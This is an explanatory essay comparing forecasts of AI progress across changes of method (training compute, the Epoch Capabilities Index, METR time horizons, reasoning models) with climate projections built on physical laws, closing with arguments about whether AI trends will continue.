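# Extrapolating AI progress across paradigm shifts, compared with climate projection under fixed physical laws

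## AI trends and the changes of method behind them

Extrapolating AI progress means forecasting the abilities of future AI systems by extending a curve through the results of past ones. Forecasters often do this because some of these curves have been nearly straight for years and no accepted theory derives the abilities of next year's systems from anything more basic. Climate scientists also project decades ahead, but they work from physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that still hold when circumstances change. AI developers have changed their main way of improving systems about three times since 2010, so a forecaster who extends an AI trend has to justify expecting it to continue when the process behind it may change.

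A paradigm is the main method developers use to improve the strongest AI systems in a given period. A trend break is a lasting change in the slope or level of a measured trend. A new paradigm may or may not bring a trend break, and only the measured data can show whether it did.

### How developers build a language model

Most of these systems are language models, and their training starts with pretraining. The model predicts what comes next at each point in a very large body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should assign a high probability to "Paris". If it does not, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters.

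Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, which may include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to a primer by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI development, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a faulty intermediate step was not penalised if the answer was correct. The model still learned to write long chains of reasoning, and longer chains gave better answers. A language model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

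Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 45 million times as much. Inference-time compute is what a trained model uses to answer a query. A model asked to multiply two long numbers can answer at once or write out the partial products first, which takes more computation but is more likely to give the right answer. The original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think at greater length, but reinforcement learning enabled models to make good use of the extra computation.

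Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that reach the same capability with less training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and scored at least as well across a broad set of tests. Analysts can count compute, at least roughly, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from comparisons like this one.

### How the two main measures work

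A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score, and any single benchmark is useful for only a few years. While it is too hard, weak and middling models all score near zero; once it is too easy, they all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing many models and many benchmarks on one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The formula is

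score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, two units above it 88%, and three units above it 95%. Beyond that point further improvement hardly shows, and a harder benchmark has to take over.

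A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Only differences matter in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. On Epoch's published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

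The method assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A developer that focused on one kind of skill could therefore shift the index even if its models' other skills changed little.

The other measure starts from human working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, calls it the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled about 170 tasks and paid attention to how long professionals needed for each. The tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours in length. Picking out the shell script among four files took three seconds, for example, and speeding up a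 program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. Each AI system then made about eight attempts at every task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

p(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, measured as the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The parameter β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At a ratio of five, a system with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and 20% of the time on tasks of about nine hours.

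The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 reasoning model. Over that period, the fitted horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR has since enlarged its task suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the current version as 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, five research-engineering problems and 66 software actions that each take under a minute. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

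METR's chart has been compared to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the Keeling Curve plots a direct measurement of a physical quantity, whereas the time horizon is a statistical estimate. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is also an expert's estimate, because valid timings were missing. Equal steps on the chart also don't mean equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI systems, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

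Neither measure uses release dates or training compute in its fit. Analysts estimate each model's score first and then plot it against the calendar, so the steady rise is a finding rather than something built into the method. For the same reason, they can use the scores across a change of paradigm without adjusting them. But neither formula represents how the models were built, so analysts cannot use either one to tell when the rise will slow or speed up.

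### Deep learning, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning models

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the leading method between about 2010 and 2012. Many accounts date it from AlexNet, which beat earlier techniques by a wide margin in a 2012 image-recognition contest. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, prefer 2010. Researchers had trained networks on graphics processors since the mid-2000s, networks roughly as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and the leading speech-recognition laboratories had turned to deep learning before the contest.

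In those years, developers scaled the size and depth of networks and the graphics hardware used to train them. No single quantity predicted ability across fields. In image and speech recognition, the best predictor of a system's performance was probably whether it was a deep network, followed by its size.

Scaled-up pretraining became the dominant method between about 2018 and 2020. OpenAI trained a series of increasingly large language models on increasing amounts of text. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1 in June 2018, 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 in February 2019, 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in May 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in March 2023. Each generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before.

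Training compute became the best single predictor of how capable a language model would be. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues treated it as a measurable proxy for progress in the whole field, citing 2020 work by Kaplan and others on how performance improves with scale. Forecasters who could estimate how much compute a company would buy could now say something about a model that did not yet exist.

The reasoning paradigm became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Under this paradigm, developers scaled up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let models reason longer before replying. The reinforcement learning initially cost little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for this phase of DeepSeek-R1's training, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining one model.

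After this change, total training compute became a less reliable predictor of performance, as DeepSeek's models show. R1 started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, and the further training raised total compute by less than a fifth, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Yet the ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7. A forecaster who knew only the two compute totals would have expected the models to perform almost alike. The amount of reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning allowed per answer would have been better predictors, but outsiders can rarely observe either for the leading models. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

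### The growth of training compute also changed pace

Training compute, the input to AI progress, has not grown at a steady rate. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, counting only the final training run of each, and found three separate trends. The yearly rates below are calculated from their doubling times.

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
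|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular scale | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large scale | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density roughly every two years. Researchers were in effect relying on cheaper hardware. Since then, most of the growth has come from higher spending and less of it from better hardware, according to Epoch AI. Extending the earlier trend from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted about a hundredfold increase, but at the rate Sevilla and colleagues fitted for those years, training compute grew about 40-million-fold.

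The level of compute jumped in 2015, when large companies began to train systems that used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the existing trend, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. This part of the history is less secure, because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and chose a statistical threshold afterwards. They are not confident in the division, and they say the slower growth among the large models may be noise.

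A trend fitted to a short record of AI compute later appeared to break, but that conclusion depended on one estimate for one system. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI fitted 15 systems and found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021, Lyzhov argued that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system. The 3.4-month trend implied a factor of more than 500. Epoch's more recent table, however, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which makes GPT-3's total about 480 times larger and puts the pair almost exactly on the old trend.

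Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months. This rate covers only the leading language models, so it does not continue any row of the table above, but it is much closer to the pace of the 2010s than to that of any earlier period.

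### GPT-5 and the end of the ranking by compute

Forecasters can use growth in an input such as training compute to predict progress only while more of that input produces better models. That link visibly failed in 2025. GPT-5, released in August, was a better model than GPT-4.5, released in February, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it had probably taken less compute to train. Had GPT-5 continued the hundredfold increases of earlier generations, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted.

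Epoch's explanation is economic. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, developers could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch says the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken experiments, training data and time that it probably did not have, with competitors already ahead of it in coding.

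The reversal was not peculiar to OpenAI, as a comparison of Epoch's compute estimates with its capability scores shows.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 (128.6 to 135.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8) |
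| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably below GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 with a fiftieth of the training compute. The intervals around their scores overlap, so this evidence doesn't show that R1 is the stronger model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a sixth of its training compute. Reasoning models use more computation on each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training but isn't included in a count of training operations.

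Compute may still have predicted results among models that relied mainly on pretraining. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and found GPT-4.5 on the curve or somewhat above it. The check is informal and the curve uses only one company's models, but the result fits the other evidence that GPT-4.5 was about as good as its pretraining implied and that other developers had found a method that needed less compute.

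The GPT-5 comparison is also limited because it covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, given that its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Training compute is also hard to define, because a large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the whole budget. Further gains would then again require much larger training runs, and Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

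## What stays fixed in the climate system and what does not

To project warming, climate scientists assume a path for future emissions, work out how those emissions would change the Earth's energy balance, and use physical laws to calculate the resulting warming. The projection is conditional on emissions following the assumed path. Scientists do not simply extend the past temperature trend, because that trend can change with emissions even though the physical laws stay the same.

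### How a climate model turns emissions into warming

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates what happens in each cell in short time steps. Conservation of energy, mass and momentum constrains every step. Air that leaves one cell must carry its heat and momentum into a neighbouring one. The model also calculates radiative transfer, which is how much sunlight and heat radiation each layer of air absorbs, emits and lets through. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation that would otherwise escape to space. When modellers add more carbon dioxide, less energy leaves the planet than arrives, and the surface warms until the two are equal again.

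Climate scientists use the word forcing for a change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²), that comes from a cause such as added carbon dioxide. Each doubling of carbon dioxide produces about the same forcing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put it at about 3.9 W/m² in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. For a rise in concentration from C₀ to C, the forcing is

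F = 3.9 × log₂(C / C₀)

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the carbon dioxide concentration as about 278 parts per million in 1750 and 425.6 in 2025. That is 0.61 of a doubling, so the formula gives a forcing of 2.4 W/m², close to the paper's more detailed estimate of 2.37. Because forcing depends on the logarithm of the concentration, an exponential rise in carbon dioxide should produce roughly linear warming, as *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) points out. Warming would depart from that straight line if the concentration stopped rising exponentially.

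The IPCC's best estimate of the transient warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 1.8 °C. This is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise. The ocean is still absorbing heat at that point, so the eventual warming would be greater. Dividing 1.8 °C by 3.9 W/m², the forcing from the doubling, gives about 0.46 °C of warming for each W/m² of forcing.

Conservation of energy explains why a single ratio can work. The energy that a forcing adds has two main ways to go: the warmer planet radiates more of it to space, and the deep ocean takes up the rest. As long as both flows grow in proportion to the warming T,

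F = λT + κT, so T = F / (λ + κ)

Here λ is the extra radiation the planet loses per degree of warming, and κ is the heat the deep ocean takes up per degree. The IPCC's values imply that they sum to about 2.2 W/m² per degree. Energy balance is a law that holds in any climate, but scientists have to estimate λ and κ for the present climate, and their values could change.

If forcing first grows by 0.2 W/m² a decade and then by 0.5, warming speeds up from about 0.09 to about 0.23 °C a decade. The last column below shows the same calculation for the IPCC's likely range of transient warming, 1.4 to 2.2 °C per doubling of CO₂.

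| Growth of forcing (W/m² per decade) | Warming at 1.8 °C per doubling (°C per decade) | Warming at 1.4 to 2.2 °C per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.34 |

A forecaster who extended the earlier, slower trend for three decades after the change would predict 0.28 °C of further warming, whereas the forcing implies 0.69 °C. The warming rate changed, but each W/m² of forcing still produces 0.46 °C, so a forecaster who knew the new forcing would predict the faster warming.

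The ratio also fits the whole record. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity had added 3.10 W/m² of forcing by 2025, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83. Multiplying by 0.46 gives 1.43 °C of warming, and the measured temperature in 2025 was 1.39 °C above the 1850 to 1900 average. This checks consistency more than it tests the ratio, because scientists relied partly on historical warming to estimate the 1.8 °C.

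### Breaks in the temperature record

Global temperature was roughly flat from about 1940 to 1970 and has since risen by about 0.2 °C a decade. There is a clear statistical break around 1970. The usual explanation is that aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, reflected enough sunlight to offset the warming from accumulating greenhouse gases. Temperatures climbed once that warming exceeded the cooling from aerosols. A forecaster in 1970 who extended the trend of the previous thirty years would have predicted almost no warming.

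Some apparent breaks in the warming trend turn out to be noise. In the early 2000s many people thought that warming had slowed or stopped, but later analysis found that the slowdown was never statistically significant. The current dispute is about whether warming has accelerated. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) examined four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 with changepoint models, which identify dates when the slope of a series changes by more than random variation would explain. It found no significant change in the warming trend after the 1970s. In Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds*, Beaulieu stressed that warming might be accelerating even though the change is not yet detectable.

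Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, applied the same kind of test after removing some of the natural variation. They modelled temperature as

x(t) = g(t) + c_V V(t) + c_N N(t) + c_S S(t) + ε

where g is a smooth long-term trend, V measures volcanic particles in the air, N tracks El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), S is the number of sunspots, and ε is the remaining noise. Each of the three natural factors acts with a delay of some months. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the coefficients and delays, subtracted the three natural terms from the data and tested what was left.

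In the unadjusted data they found no significant change either, even with 2024 included. In the adjusted data they found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records. The warming rate after the break was 0.34 to 0.42 °C a decade, depending on the record. Without the very hot years 2023 and 2024, the result still reached 95% confidence in two of the five.

Foster and Rahmstorf's estimate of the current warming rate also depends on which curve they fit. A smoothly accelerating curve gives 0.25 to 0.29 °C a decade, and a line with a single bend gives 0.34 to 0.42. They describe the two estimates as incompatible and prefer the bent line because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to successive ten-year periods. Both curves fit well enough to reject a constant rate of warming, but extending them to 2040 would give quite different temperatures.

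Other scientists disagree about how much the result proves. Lenssen calls the methods generally sound but objects that nobody can remove El Niño perfectly and that the significance tests ignore this uncertainty. *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery of whether global warming is speeding up* (Paddison, 2026) reports that the climate scientist Michael Mann saw no evidence of acceleration, while Katharine Hayhoe thought the study had detected what scientists had long predicted. Beaulieu told Paddison that only further monitoring would show whether the change was lasting. *Space-time signatures of surface warming accelerations since 1970* (Beaulieu, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) had looked at regions separately and found coherent areas where warming had sped up since 1970.

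Some acceleration in warming is expected because forcing has grown faster. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² in the decade from 2000 and by 0.6 W/m² in the decade from 2010, mainly because cleaner air reduced the cooling from aerosols. At the IPCC's best estimate of the climate's response, 0.46 °C per W/m², warming should have risen from 0.18 to 0.28 °C per decade. The measured trends were 0.18 and 0.35 °C per decade. The faster growth in forcing would therefore account for a little over half of the increase, with no change in how the climate responds. Natural variation could explain the rest, since ten years is a short time for measuring a trend, but so could an error in the forcing estimate or a stronger response than the IPCC's best estimate.

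Climate models show a similar change. Lenssen found that their average warming rate rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, although individual runs overlapped a great deal between the periods. Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 0.27 °C per decade for 2016–2025, with a likely range of 0.2–0.4 °C, and attribute the high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker aerosol cooling. They also show that this rate has risen and fallen with the growth of forcing. Part of that agreement comes from their method, which uses the forcing estimates to calculate the human share of the warming.

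Foster and Rahmstorf extended their trend line, and the reaction is relevant to anyone who extends an AI trend. If warming continues at the rate since the break, it will pass 1.5 °C between 2026 and 2029, depending on the temperature record. In a comment on Lenssen's article, Foster stressed that this was conditional and that the outcome depends on why the last decade warmed so fast, which the study did not try to establish. Lenssen considered the date reasonable but thought that trustworthy predictions of the future rate require knowing the mechanism. A speed-up caused by removing aerosols cannot continue indefinitely, because there is only so much pollution to remove, whereas one caused by a stronger response to forcing could persist.

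### How well did past projections do?

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures observed only after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. The modellers therefore could not have adjusted their models to fit those temperatures. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the two included zero.

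By this standard 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time. Four projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because the modeller assumed the wrong emissions, and in eight of the 17 the assumed forcing had grown significantly faster or slower than the real one. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

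implied transient response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, set at 3.7 W/m². After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Part of the improvement may reflect wider margins of error, because estimates of past forcing are uncertain.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which included three scenarios. They called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the group of gases that includes the old refrigerants. The projection therefore overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 21% (1.54/1.27), which is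 within the margin of error.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The correction raised some scores and lowered others.

| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
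| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario C (low emissions) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Several projections from the 1970s were right partly by luck. They left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made the warming per unit of forcing too high, and every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made the total forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled. Even so, all 17 projections scored above zero on both measures. For the early ones, the comparison with a "no change" forecast is demanding, because scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for some decades, and extending that trend would have given a forecast no warmer than "no change".

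The correction for forcing makes sense only if the response is stable. Suppose that each W/m² had produced 0.3 °C of warming in the 1970s and 0.6 °C in the 2000s. A model that was right about the 1970s would look wrong later, and an analyst could not separate a mistake about emissions from a mistake about the climate. Hausfather and colleagues assume a constant ratio of warming to forcing because theory predicts one when forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean has hardly warmed, and earlier research suggests that the twentieth century met those conditions.

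These conditions do not hold in Hansen's scenario C, where forcing was roughly constant after 2000. Temperature continued to rise because the simulated ocean was still warming in response to earlier forcing. The ratio of warming to forcing therefore came out too high, even though the model was the same as in scenarios A and B.

An AI forecaster would need a similarly stable ratio between inputs and capability to adjust a missed forecast for the compute that developers actually used. DeepSeek-R1 showed that training compute alone does not have a stable ratio to capability, and nobody measures the algorithmic input directly.

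### Tests of learned models in unfamiliar conditions

Climate researchers have also tested models that learn their rules from data instead. Many clouds are smaller than the cells of a global climate model, so modellers represent their effects with simplified formulas. Some researchers replace these formulas with neural networks that learn from more detailed simulations. They can then change the simulated climate and compare the network's predictions with the detailed simulation's results.

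Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, trained a network on simulations of a reference climate for an idealised planet covered by ocean, then ran it with different sea surface temperatures. The network still worked when the pattern of temperatures changed, even where the sea was up to 3 °C warmer than anything in the training data. The pattern of heating was similar to that in the detailed simulation, though somewhat weaker and more spread out.

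When Rasp and colleagues warmed the whole ocean in steps up to 4 °C, their network failed in the much warmer climates. They then trained another network on half a year of data from the reference climate and half a year from the climate 4 °C warmer, and it handled the climates in between. They concluded that such a network can interpolate between extremes but cannot extrapolate far beyond its training climate.

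*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. Saturated air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so air 4 °C warmer can hold about 30% more, which may exceed every value in the training data. Relative humidity, the share of that maximum the air contains, changes much less. When the researchers rewrote the inputs in such terms, their networks remained accurate across a wide range of climates in tests separate from a running climate model. The networks still learned from data, but the researchers had used physics to choose quantities whose relations carry over to a warmer world. *CERA* (2025) uses a climate 4 °C warmer as a stringent test of another method and compares its results with Beucler's.

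In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. They removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest on the five-point scale, from one version's training data. This version was about as accurate as the others for global weather, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 cyclones. Its accuracy on ordinary weather did not reveal this failure. When Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

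Learned models can therefore work in new conditions if the training data include sufficiently similar conditions, or if researchers know which relations will still hold. A good fit to past data does not show that either is true.

### Limits of the physical models

Physical climate models also contain formulas that researchers fitted to data, especially for clouds. Modellers tune these formulas, so a good match with past temperatures is not always independent evidence that a model is right. This was one reason Hausfather and colleagues looked only at the years after publication. A cloud formula tuned to today's climate could become inaccurate in a warmer one, much like Rasp's network, but the conservation laws would still limit the resulting errors. Uncertainty about clouds is a major reason the IPCC's range for transient warming is as wide as 1.4 to 2.2 °C.

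The response to forcing can also change as the planet warms, which changes the value of λ in the equation above. Snow and ice reflect sunlight, so melting them causes extra warming, but this effect weakens once there is little ice left to melt. Scientists also do not fully understand some recent changes. Forster and colleagues estimate that the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving and leaving, rose from 0.40 W/m² in 1976–1995 to 1.04 W/m² in 2006–2025. Researchers are still investigating a rapid increase in 2023 and 2024. A decline in low clouds contributed to the longer rise. This decline counts as forcing if cleaner air caused it, but if warming caused it, the climate's response is stronger than it would otherwise be, and future warming will be too.

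Even the distinction between forcing and response is partly a convention. Forster and colleagues count smoke from all fires as forcing, although warming can make fires worse. A drop in fire smoke accounted for 0.11 of the 0.13 W/m² rise in total forcing between 2024 and 2025. Wetlands also release more methane as they warm, and this methane is not counted in human emissions.

Tipping elements are a more serious difficulty. These parts of the climate system, such as the large ice sheets, may shift into a different state once warming passes a threshold, and may not return if temperatures later fall. Energy would still be conserved, but warming might no longer be proportional to forcing. The success of past projections is weak evidence about this risk, because Hausfather and colleagues scored them only on global average temperature, over periods of up to 40 years in which forcing mostly grew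 gradually.

Human choices determine emissions, which physics does not predict. Most older projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by up to 40 parts per million, and some had the concentration growing twice as fast as it did. A single regulation can also change the forcing quickly. When the International Maritime Organization tightened its limits on sulphur in ship fuel in 2020, sulphur dioxide emissions from shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes to 2.0 million within a year, which removed some of the cooling that this pollution had caused.

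Climate scientists publish several scenarios instead of one forecast. Each scenario combines assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy, and models calculate the warming that would follow. Under the same physical laws, warming continues if emissions stay high and stops around the time carbon dioxide emissions reach zero.

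## The view that the trend outlives the methods behind it

Some forecasters extend AI trends across changes of method without claiming that any law guarantees the result. They expect developers to replace a method once it stops producing gains, and the replacement to continue from about the same point. The writer Scott Alexander made the fullest case for this view in two essays published in May 2026. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new method would delay progress much less than sceptics suppose. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who expects progress to level off soon needs a reason for the timing.

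### Why a new method might start where the old one stops

Alexander was answering the common argument that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most work as well as people can, and that AGI therefore needs a new paradigm and must be far away. He thinks the conclusion fails even if the premise is true.

The new paradigm may not differ much from the current one. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. By his account, two well-known sceptics hold similar views. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

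Laboratories also have little reason to bet on an untried method while extra compute still improves the current one. Alexander expects that if scaling stopped working, there would be a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already have, and then scaling would resume from where it left off.

The new method would also run on existing hardware. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which a laboratory would not have to repeat. According to a calculation published with the online essay *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps about what a human brain performs in a lifetime, costs roughly $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. GPT-3 used about the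 same amount of compute, so a small team could now afford to test a new idea at a scale that only a few companies could reach in 2020. The same calculation suggests that cheap compute and growing research budgets should not, on their own, raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

The shift to reasoning models partly fits this account. DeepSeek-R1 started from an existing pretrained model, so the new method began where the old one had stopped. But developers seem to have adopted it because it was cheaper, not because pretraining had clearly failed. This supports Alexander's conclusion, because progress need not pause if the next method arrives before the last one stops producing gains. The shift is weaker evidence about the kind of change LeCun has in mind, because reasoning training was added to a language model. A method that could not start from a language model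 would have to reach the same level by itself, perhaps on chips that suit it less well.

Alexander also expects the next method to improve "at the same rate" as the last, and nothing in the argument so far supports that. Spare compute and existing candidate methods could explain why progress resumes quickly, but the new method might then improve faster or slower than the last.

### Money, talent and incentives as the cause of the trend

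Progress may have kept a steady rate because the trend never depended on any one technique. Companies earn more from better models, so they hire researchers and buy computers, and the researchers look for whatever works. If so, an analyst who lists the known causes of progress and finds a limit to each will tend to forecast a slowdown too early, because nobody has yet thought of most of the ways around those limits.

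Alexander uses a version of this to answer the worry that researchers find the easy discoveries first. He argues that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, and that the extra effort roughly cancels the extra difficulty, so advances keep coming at about the same rate. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it, so he expects advances to come faster.

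On this view, the rate of progress depends on how fast the inputs grow, so a forecaster still has to predict the inputs. Their growth rate has changed before, as it did for training compute around 2010, and a company with flat spending would not sustain the recent fivefold annual growth. If capability rises steadily only because effort rises exponentially, progress should slow when investors or power grids can no longer support that growth, even if researchers never run out of ideas.

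### Several trends that agree

Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that confidence in a trend should rise when separate measures agree. He notes that AI progress has no natural metric, as climate change has in temperature, so forecasts long relied on intuition. He now sees two kinds of direct evidence, METR's time horizons and the revenue of AI companies, which have different weaknesses. METR's tasks are unusually well defined and may not represent ordinary jobs, whereas revenue reflects what customers pay to use AI in their actual work. Since both have risen quickly, Schubert puts the burden of proof on those who expect a sharp slowdown.

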